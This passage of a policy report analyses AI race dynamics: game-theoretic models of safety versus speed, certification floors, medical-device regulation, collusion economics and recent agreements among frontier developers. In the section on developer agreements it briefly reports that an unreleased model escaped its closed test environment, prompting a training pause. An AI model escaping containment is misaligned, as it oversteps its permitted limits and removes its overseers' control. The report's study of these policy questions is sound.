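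Developers may also copy whatever has worked for others. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that makes it lose the prize.

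Suppose that the finish is near and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Counting prizes per unit of time, two safe developers get 0.5 each, and a safe one facing an unsafe one gets nothing. If the chance of disaster is p, an unsafe developer gets 1.5(1 − p) against a safe rival and half that against another unsafe one. Everyone is better off in a safe population than in an unsafe one if

0.5 > 0.75(1 − p), which means p > 33%.

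But safe behaviour spreads only if it does better on average against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals:

0.5 + 0 > 1.5(1 − p) + 0.75(1 − p), which means p > 78%.

When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour takes over even though all the developers would be better off without it. Han and colleagues found that this range widens in larger groups. The same calculation for five developers raises the upper limit from 78% to about 94%.

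A larger group of developers is more likely to contain at least one that ignores safety and wins. If each developer has a 20% chance of being that careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 36% in a group of two and 67% in a group of five. By this logic, removing the careless developers is best, whatever their capability. A certification rule would do this if careless developers failed the assessment, but in the device industry notified bodies rarely refused anyone on safety grounds. A high fee would instead remove developers with little money.

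### Rivals that give up, wait or gamble

Economists have studied similar races for patents since the 1970s. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, early models related the number of firms to the speed of their research. In later models, firms can see each other's progress, and a firm that has fallen far behind may become discouraged. If laggards have already given up, a rule that forces them out will hardly affect the leader. These models do not include a disaster that would hurt every firm, so they are a better guide to speed than to safety.

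Having fewer competitors can also speed up innovation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites 2005 work by Aghion and colleagues on an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. The usual explanation is that evenly matched firms innovate to pull ahead of each other, but when competition is very intense, laggards see too little profit in catching up. If AI development followed this pattern, removing firms from a crowded field could make the remaining ones faster. The extra speed would reduce safety if it came from shorter tests, but not necessarily if it came from better research methods.

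Even with only two firms, competition can lead to releasing too early or waiting too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two companies that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. If being first brings a large enough advantage, both may release too early. But if private tests are unreliable and the two systems are similar, each company may prefer to wait to see whether its rival's product is dangerous. They may then release less, or later, than would be best for them jointly. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that chance is high enough, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

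*Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that two firms may race or hold back, depending on the level of danger. When the danger is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels either can happen, and at high levels only restraint can. A rule that left exactly two developers would therefore not guarantee caution, particularly if both thought the risk was small.

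Models also differ on whether a large lead makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always does, because the leader can give up some of it to take precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may gamble on an unsafe technology that a closer competitor would not need. If so, removing a weak but hostile competitor could reduce the danger, contrary to the calculation for the three weakest teams.

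Much of the disagreement is therefore about what weak competitors can do. Their departure makes little difference if they can neither win nor cause a disaster, but it could make the race safer if they can win by luck, do serious damage themselves or provoke the leader by taking risks. The models' results differ less for the leader's close rivals, whose departure usually reduces the pressure on the leader.

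### How people and companies behave

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is limited, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* acknowledges. Its experiment paired 338 participants. In each round, players moved forward one step if they chose Safe development and one and a half if they chose Unsafe, but each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

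The results did not support the study's main preregistered predictions. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original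 predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

The experiment included only two-player races, so it could not test the effect of adding competitors. Earlier contest experiments reviewed in the paper provide indirect evidence. People often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Adding evenly matched competitors lowers everyone's chance of winning, so it might also encourage risk-taking. But this may not apply to AI developers, who have lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider, while participants in an experiment risk only a small payment.

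The incentive for real AI developers to cut testing is better documented than their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. Neither point establishes how much testing developers have given up because a rival was close.

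A better study would compare how long a developer tested each model with how close its nearest rival was at the time. If testing shortened whenever a rival caught up and lengthened again when the developer pulled ahead, competition would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to know what the tests covered, because automation can make a shorter review just as thorough.

Like AI developers, drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this mainly to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of their safety failures. If that explanation is right, making AI developers pay for the harm they cause, or holding them all to a minimum safety standard, could reduce the danger without removing any competitors.

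## How certification changes the speed and safety of a race

Even if no developer drops out, certification changes a race by slowing releases and setting a minimum safety standard. It can backfire if it makes winning more valuable, if developers rush to release models before it takes effect, or if they move their work to a country that doesn't require it. Most of these effects depend on which developers it covers.

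### Adding a safety floor to the race model

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the risk of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. The model has no regulator, so this report adds one in its own calculations below. In these calculations, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, both teams know each other's capability, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The leader wins ties.

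Without a floor, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the leader chose a higher level, the rival could win by taking fewer precautions.

Now suppose that both must have a safety level of at least 0.3. To beat a leader with a safety level of s, the rival would have to go below s − 0.2, but the rule forbids anything below 0.3. The leader therefore cannot lose as long as

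s − 0.2 ≤ 0.3, or s ≤ 0.5.

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, well above the legal minimum, because a safer AI is more likely to succeed and the leader no longer has to fear a rival that takes no precautions. The risk falls to 50%.

If the same floor of 0.3 applies only to the leader, the required precautions set it back by more than its lead of 0.2. The rival then wins with a safety level just under 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. With a leader-only floor of 0.5, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the risk is 70%. This is lower than the risk with no rule, but the leader still loses.

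| Floor | Risk if it covers both | Risk if it covers only the leader | Risk if it covers only the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 59% | 99% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 0% |

A weak floor on the leader alone is the most dangerous rule in the table. A floor of 0.21 is just strict enough to make the leader lose the race, and the rival has to give up nearly all its precautions to win. A floor on the rival alone works as well as one on both, because the leader's caution depends on how far the rival can cut its own. A law that regulated the most capable developer but exempted its closest challenger would therefore do the opposite of what works in the model.

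Coverage matters more here than fees or delays, which affect the race only if they change the gap between the leader and its rival. If both pay the same fee or wait equally long, the leader is still 0.2 ahead. But exempting the rival adds 40 percentage points, twice the lead, to the risk at every floor in the table. These results assume that the regulator can measure safety and catch anyone who cheats. If a developer can pass the tests without making its model safer, the real floor is lower than the official one.

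### A larger prize and a less certain winner

A floor can also prevent the added risk that arises when certification makes winning more valuable. Suppose winning is worth 2 to each developer, a rival's success 1 and a disaster 0. Enmity is then 0.5, and without a floor the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If certification keeps later competitors out of the market and doubles the value of winning to 4, a rival's success is worth a quarter as much as winning. Enmity rises to 0.75, safety falls to 0.2/0.75 = 0.27, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 73%. But if both developers must also meet a floor of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.5 in either case. The larger prize increases risk when certification is expensive but its safety standard is too low to constrain the developers.

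A developer that takes more care than its rival doesn't always lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard in which luck plays a part. It calculates the frontrunner's chance of winning from its lead and the uncertainty of the technology, and gives a developer that races an advantage of 0.15 over one that pauses. The table applies its formula to some illustrative values.

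| Lead | Uncertainty | Leader's chance if both pause | Leader's chance if only the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 52% |

A rule that binds only the leader makes the leader less likely to win than a rival if its lead is smaller than the advantage the rival gains from racing. The rule matters much less when the outcome depends mostly on luck. One-sided rules are therefore riskiest in a close race where small differences in speed decide who wins.

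People may also respond directly to a rival's carelessness, as participants did in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The paper recommends rules that reduce this kind of retaliation. A minimum safety standard covering both players would remove the provocation, but this is a prediction, since the experiment did not include a regulated group.

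### Standards for model makers and the companies that adapt their models

The effect of safety rules also depends on whether they cover the company that builds a general-purpose model, the company that adapts it for customers, or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak minimum safety standard for the adapter alone can make the final product less safe, because the model's maker can leave the safety work to the adapter.

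In a simplified version of their model, the revenue split is fixed in advance, and each company earns €1 for every unit of safety in the final product. Adding x units costs a company x²/2. Without a rule, each adds one unit, because further units would cost more than they earned. The product then has a safety level of 2, and the maker's profit is €2 − €0.50 = €1.50.

Now suppose the law requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. If the maker adds nothing, the adapter must add all 1.8 units. This costs €1.62 of the €1.80 it earns, so it stays in business. The maker earns €1.80 without spending anything, which is better than €1.50. The law has reduced safety from 2 to 1.8. Requiring the maker to add at least one unit as well would bring the level back to 2.

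Laufer and colleagues found that suitable safety floors for both companies can even leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Similarly, the leader in the race model takes more care once it knows that its rival's safety cannot drop below a certain level.

The backfiring may depend on how simple the model is. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find it in a model with one provider and several firms that build on its AI. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates fees with the firms, which add their own training and compete for customers. Safety is profitable because accidents are expensive. For example, a travel agency may lose customers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

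In this model, each firm has a target for total safety, beyond which more training would cost it more than the accidents it would prevent. The firm supplies whatever part of that target the provider does not. Suppose the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40. The table uses invented numbers to show how different rules would work.

| Rule | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
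| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Provider must supply at least 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Provider must supply at least 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Finished product must have at least 90 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Finished product must have at least 130 | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Regulation raises total safety only when it requires more than the market would supply without it. A requirement of 70 for the provider shifts work from the firms to the provider without making the product any safer. A regulator that saw the provider's spending rise by 75% might easily conclude, wrongly, that safety had improved.

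Strict rules can also drive the provider out of the market. Suppose access to the model is worth €3 million to each of ten firms, and the provider collects half of the €30 million total in fees. It can afford a standard that costs €10 million, but it would leave the market if the standard cost €20 million. If the firms could switch to a free open-weight model, which anyone can download, they could negotiate lower fees. If total fees fell to €8 million, the provider could not afford even the €10 million standard.

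The firms might then turn to the free open-weight model, and Tsoy found that this would generally leave them with less total safety. In the example, if a rule required 120 units of safety from the provider, firms could end up using the open-weight model and stopping at their own target of 100. A rule for the finished product would avoid this because it would apply whichever model a firm used, but it could also make some firms give up AI altogether.

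Tsoy's results differ most from the race models on competition. In the model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it does not get the full benefit of its work. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it is a better guide to everyday failures in AI products than to a contest between frontier developers, in which a disaster could hurt people who are not their customers.

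### How a delay compares with a lead

A medical device certificate often takes 13 to 24 months to obtain. In MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), manufacturers reported an average of 19.5 months for the quality system and 21.8 months for the technical documentation.

Leads in AI are much shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on a combined index of AI abilities, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

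These leads change from week to week. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when someone releases a better open-weight model.

Suppose a country required certificates for closed models but could not enforce the rule against open-weight developers abroad. If closed models had a 93-day lead over open-weight ones, a 30-day review would cut it to 63 days, and a 90-day review would cut it to three. A 13-month review would leave the closed models on sale about ten months behind the exempt ones, and a 21.8-month review would leave them nearly 19 months behind. This assumes the exempt developers keep up their pace. If they learn a lot from each closed model that comes out, delaying those models would slow the exempt developers too.

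A developer that loses its lead in released products during a certification review may still have the most capable system. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If training continues during the review, the delay has little effect on the race to build the most capable system, unless lost revenue forces the developer to cut research. The delay also does little to make training more careful.

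The delay also stays constant if training continues during reviews. A developer that plans a release every four months, with a one-month review, still releases every four months, and each model comes out one month later than it would have without the review. If the developer has to stop work on the next model during each review, every cycle takes five months instead of four. After three cycles it has lost three months, about the whole lead over Kimi.

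How much safety a pause in training buys also depends on whether the rival pauses. In one of the strategies studied in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer that is behind always races, while the leader goes ahead to a certain distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the rival is three months behind and moves at full speed, the leader can pause for three months before the rival draws level. Suppose safety research advances 0.4 months for every month that passes, measured in months of full-speed AI development. The pause would reduce the leader's distance from the threshold by

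3 × 0.4 = 1.2 months.

If the leader had been six months ahead of the threshold, it would still be 4.8 months ahead when its rival arrived. To close the gap completely, both would have to pause for 15 months. A rule that covers only the leader can therefore provide a little time for safety research, and the size of the lead limits how much.

A regulator could shorten reviews without lowering the standard. According to MedTech Europe, more than half of the certification time passes before the review begins or after it ends. If so, notified bodies spend less than 11 of the 21.8 months reviewing the technical documentation. Experience also helps, since 77% of manufacturers found that later product assessments went faster, although quality system assessments did not. An AI regulator that reviewed the same few developers several times a year might also get faster, especially if its staff could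 start testing while a model was still in training.

### Whether companies move elsewhere

Opponents of AI rules often argue that strict rules will drive AI development to other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes this argument, reports that OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers move to places with minimal oversight. The device industry offers some indirect evidence on whether the warning is right.

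Many manufacturers no longer launch new devices in the EU first. Before the MDR, 72% of large device makers in MedTech Europe's survey preferred the EU for a new device's first approval. Afterwards, 39% did, while the share preferring the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Among small and medium-sized manufacturers, the EU's share fell from 77% to 58%. The declines of 33% and 19% mentioned earlier are therefore in percentage points, and the share of large companies preferring the EU fell by almost half.

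Companies have moved less of their research than their product launches out of the EU. In the survey by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, more than half of the manufacturers that no longer launched innovations in the EU launched them elsewhere, most often in the United States. But almost 70% of companies had kept their research and development in the EU over the previous five years, while about 15% had moved some of it out and 4% had moved all of it. Around a third of those with factories in the EU planned to move at least some production, although they also blamed energy prices, wages and staff shortages.

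This difference makes sense because the MDR applies to devices sold in the EU, wherever their makers are based. A company that moves its laboratory to Boston still needs a certificate to sell to a hospital in Berlin, and can avoid it only by staying out of the European market. Similarly, an AI rule that applied to every model sold in a country would give developers little reason to move their researchers. A rule that applied only to training within the country would give them much more reason to move, because they could train abroad and still sell the model at home.

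The United States is also an odd choice for companies looking for minimal oversight, since the FDA assesses riskier devices before sale. The manufacturers seem to want faster, more predictable decisions. That is a reason to take delays seriously, but it doesn't support the claim that any safety standard will drive companies away.

The true shift may be smaller than reported, because trade associations conducted both surveys while campaigning for lighter rules, and MedTech Europe asked respondents to recall their earlier preferences from memory. A shift in where companies launch first might also matter less for an AI race than it does for patients. If a developer released a model in another country first, European customers would wait longer, but the developer would still build its next model just as fast.

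### Rushes before a deadline

A new rule gives companies a reason to act before it starts. In the year before the MDR applied, device makers hurried to renew certificates under the old directives so they could keep selling for several more years without meeting the new requirements. *MDR's Day One* (Oakes, 2021) quotes Sabina Hoekstra-van den Bosch of the notified body TÜV SÜD, who described "massive renewals" in 2020. She attributed them to the one-year postponement of the MDR and to the pandemic, which prevented the on-site audits that new certificates required. Some manufacturers may therefore have renewed because they had no other way to stay on the market.

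The expiry dates of the old certificates are consistent with a rush. These are the figures that the European Commission published in January 2023.

| Period | Old certificates expiring |
|---|---|
| 26 May to December 2021 | 1,139 |
| 2022 | 2,370 |
| 2023 | 4,311 |
| January to 26 May 2024 | 17,095 |

About 69% of the 24,915 certificates were due to expire in the last five months. Part of this bunching came from the rules at the time rather than from a rush. Old certificates lasted up to five years, but any still running on 26 May 2024 would have ended that day. If manufacturers had renewed at an even rate, about 48% would have expired in those five months, or roughly 5,000 fewer certificates. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every certificate ran for the full five years, but it fits the low numbers for 2021 and 2022, since even renewals would have meant about 5,000 expiring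 every year.

The rush delayed the problem until 2024, when notified bodies would have had to replace most of the certificates at once. At their late-2022 pace, they expected to have issued only about 7,000 certificates under the MDR by then, so the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Manufacturers that had prepared early had paid for new certificates sooner than necessary, while those that had waited gained several years.

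Manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 to benefit from the extension, and Hoekstra-van den Bosch told RAPS that many still waited until shortly before that date. At the time of those remarks, notified bodies had received 20,242 applications, compared with more than 25,000 old certificates due to expire, and it was uncertain whether the late applications would close the gap.

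A rush could be more dangerous in AI than in medical devices. The device makers were mostly renewing certificates for products that doctors already used, and a notified body still had to check them under the old rules. An AI developer might skip tests to release a new model early. Suppose a certification rule starts on 1 January and reviews take six months. A developer that needs until 1 February to finish its tests could not release its model until August. Skipping the last month of testing and releasing on 31 December would give it seven more months of sales. If the model raised revenue by 10% at a company that takes in about $109 million a day, as OpenAI does, those months would add roughly $2.3 billion in revenue.

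Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring certificates for models already on sale, with a short grace period. The EU required this for old devices, but it set such a long deadline, and then extended it so far, that manufacturers still benefited from renewing old certificates. It would be safer to announce early that any model released after the announcement must pass the same tests within a few months of the law taking effect. A developer that rushed its release would then gain much less, and would have to withdraw the model if it failed.

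## Whether fewer firms coordinate more easily on safety

If certification leaves only a few developers, they might find it easier to agree on safety limits and keep to them. Race models in which each developer chooses only once cannot test this, because they leave out the chance to punish a rival later for breaking a promise. Economists have studied repeated competition mainly to explain price-fixing. Their standard result is that smaller groups of firms cooperate more easily, but how quickly rivals notice cheating can matter as much as the number of firms.

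### How many firms can keep an agreement

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and can earn €120 million a year between them by keeping prices high. Each gets 120/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole €120 million for a year, after which they all cut their prices and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next year's profit. At a δ of 0.95, €100 next year is worth €95 now. Keeping the agreement for good is worth

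120/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 120/(n(1 − δ)).

A firm keeps to the agreement if this is at least the €120 million it could get by cheating, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum weight that firms must place on future profits for an agreement to hold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each extra firm shrinks everyone's share of the agreed profit, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

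Future profits count for less when an AI race may end. In this report's adaptation of the formula, firms give next year's profit a weight of 0.95, but there is a 40% chance each year that one firm wins and leaves the others with nothing to protect. Next year's profit then has a weight of only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is enough to sustain coordination between two firms but not among three.

| Equal firms | Minimum weight on the next year | Highest yearly chance of the race ending at which an agreement holds |
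|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 47% |
| Three | 0.67 | 30% |
| Four | 0.75 | 21% |
| Five | 0.80 | 16% |
| Ten | 0.90 | 5% |

Developers may well think the end of the race is getting closer. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that an OpenAI measure of how well its models predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The measure cannot show when the race will end, but a developer that expects it to end soon has less reason to keep a promise.

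The formula is only a rough guide to AI. A developer that breaks a limit may win before its rivals can respond, so the temptation to cheat is greater than in a price agreement. But a disaster would also hurt the cheater, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is high.

### Slow detection and unequal firms

A period in the formula is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond. The weight of 0.57 is for a period of one year. If rivals need only six months, the weight on the next period rises to the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75.

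| Time to notice and respond | Weight on the next period | Largest group that can keep an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.32 | None |
| One year | 0.57 | Two firms |
| Six months | 0.75 | Four firms |
| Three months | 0.87 | Seven firms |

Halving the detection time therefore has the same effect here as reducing the number of competitors from four to two. A government that wants developers to coordinate could invest in monitoring instead of waiting for some of them to leave the market.

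Agreements are harder to sustain when firms are unequal. To keep to an agreement, a firm with a share s of the agreed profit must place a weight of at least 1 − s on future profits, so the smallest firm is the most likely to cheat. Four equal firms each need a weight of 0.75. If one firm has 70% and three have 10% each, the concentration index more than doubles, but the small firms need a weight of 0.9, the same as in a market of ten equal firms. Certification that left one large firm and a few weak challengers could therefore increase concentration and make an agreement less likely.

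In AI, weaker firms' objections would depend on the kind of limit. A cap on model capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, whereas a cap on the speed of progress preserves the leader's advantage. Rivals therefore have some reason to check which kind a leader proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

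### Group size in laboratory experiments

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on group size. Participants acted as companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce and could not talk to each other. Higher total output lowered the price for everyone. Some pairs held back production, groups of three came close to the level that theory predicts without cooperation, and groups of four or five produced at least that much. Meta-analyses by Engel (2007) and by Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) support the finding that two firms cooperate more than larger groups do, but it is less clear that three firms cooperate more than four.

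Competitors coordinate much more easily when they can talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had groups of two, four, six and eight compete on price, with and without a chat window. Communication raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most, probably because pairs could often cooperate without it. Groups also tended to keep prices high after the chat was switched off. If AI is similar, permission to talk could help the few leading developers coordinate on safety more than having one or two fewer competitors would.

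Unequal costs also make coordination harder. Mason, Phillips and Nowell found in 1992 that pairs with different costs cooperated less than pairs with equal costs and took longer to settle into a pattern.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about safety. Participants cooperated to get more money from imaginary customers, at no risk to themselves, and usually learned after every round what their rivals had done. An AI developer may not learn for months that a rival has started a large training run.

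### When a few companies agree to do less

A group of firms small enough to agree on more testing could also agree on less, which would save them money. European carmakers made a similar agreement about cleaning exhaust gases, for which the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021.

From 2009 to 2014, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The technology could clean the exhaust better than the law required. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and so assured each other that none would compete by exceeding the legal standard. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing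 because it had revealed the cartel.

The cartel had not fixed prices, and the Commission had never before punished one purely for holding back technical development. The US Justice Department had brought a similar case in 1969, accusing American carmakers of conspiring to delay smog-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

AI developers could treat a certification standard the same way. If the law required 1,000 hours of testing, they might agree that none would do more. They would have a particular reason to make that agreement if the regulator raised the minimum whenever one of them exceeded it.

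Such an agreement would also remove a pressure that Anthropic relies on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies then take more interest in that practice. This works only if companies differ in their safety practices, so a safety agreement should set a minimum and leave everyone free to do more. The Commission made a similar distinction in the carmakers' case. It did not object to their cooperating on a standard filler neck for AdBlue or on the quality of the fluid.

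### What frontier developers have agreed so far

The oldest standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members share safety research and, under a 2025 agreement, information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum does not limit how capable members' models may become.

Restraint has so far come mainly from companies acting alone. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its head, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought getting the rivals to agree might be difficult.

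Anthropic proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised a day later that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators on these terms.

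On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a safety agreement with the White House, called the Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

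### The dispute over how to measure a limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more demanding proposal that developers commit not to cross certain capability limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November and called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

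Pachocki suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to guessing a coin toss, and lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

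Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches them to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

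Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers.

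Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. A company that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once, so the temptation to break it would grow over time. If cheating brings k times the group's yearly profit, the minimum weight becomes 1 − 1/(kn). When k reaches 2, two firms need a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the 0.57 from the earlier example is no longer enough. They propose limiting research into better training methods as well. They still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's proposal did not name one.

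### Which of these commitments bind anyone

The closest thing to joint restraint is a statement about cryptography that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They made no promises to each other and did not announce a pause. Keeping the methods secret probably put neither at much of a disadvantage in the race, since both already had the findings.

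A promise restrains a company only if someone can check it and breaking it has a cost.

| Arrangement | What companies have undertaken | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing research and threat information | Other members, informally | Loss of reputation |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access similar to an employee's | The evaluators | Critical findings may become public |
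| White House accord | Internal controls and external audits | Auditors and board committees | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nothing yet | Nobody named | None |
| Cryptography statement | Restricted access and more safeguards | Nobody named | No agreed penalty |

The evaluators come closest to enforcement because, at Anthropic, they have the right to publish their findings. But each company made the pledge voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. None of these arrangements requires a developer to stop training if a rival continues.

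The quickest exchanges have been between two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's publication of data. That fits the experiments, in which pairs cooperated best. It is weak evidence, though, because revealing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and the two companies have an unusual amount in common, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

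### What competition law allows

A developer may legally slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together face legal risk, because an agreement to delay products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and victims can claim three times their losses.

A safety motive is not a reliable antitrust defence for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down for the sake of safety would be making almost the same argument.

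Other forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Developers can usually share methods for testing models, warn each other about attacks and write voluntary technical standards, provided they avoid subjects such as prices and release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The agreements that would do most to ease a race, such as a joint pause or a shared limit on training, are the hardest to defend.

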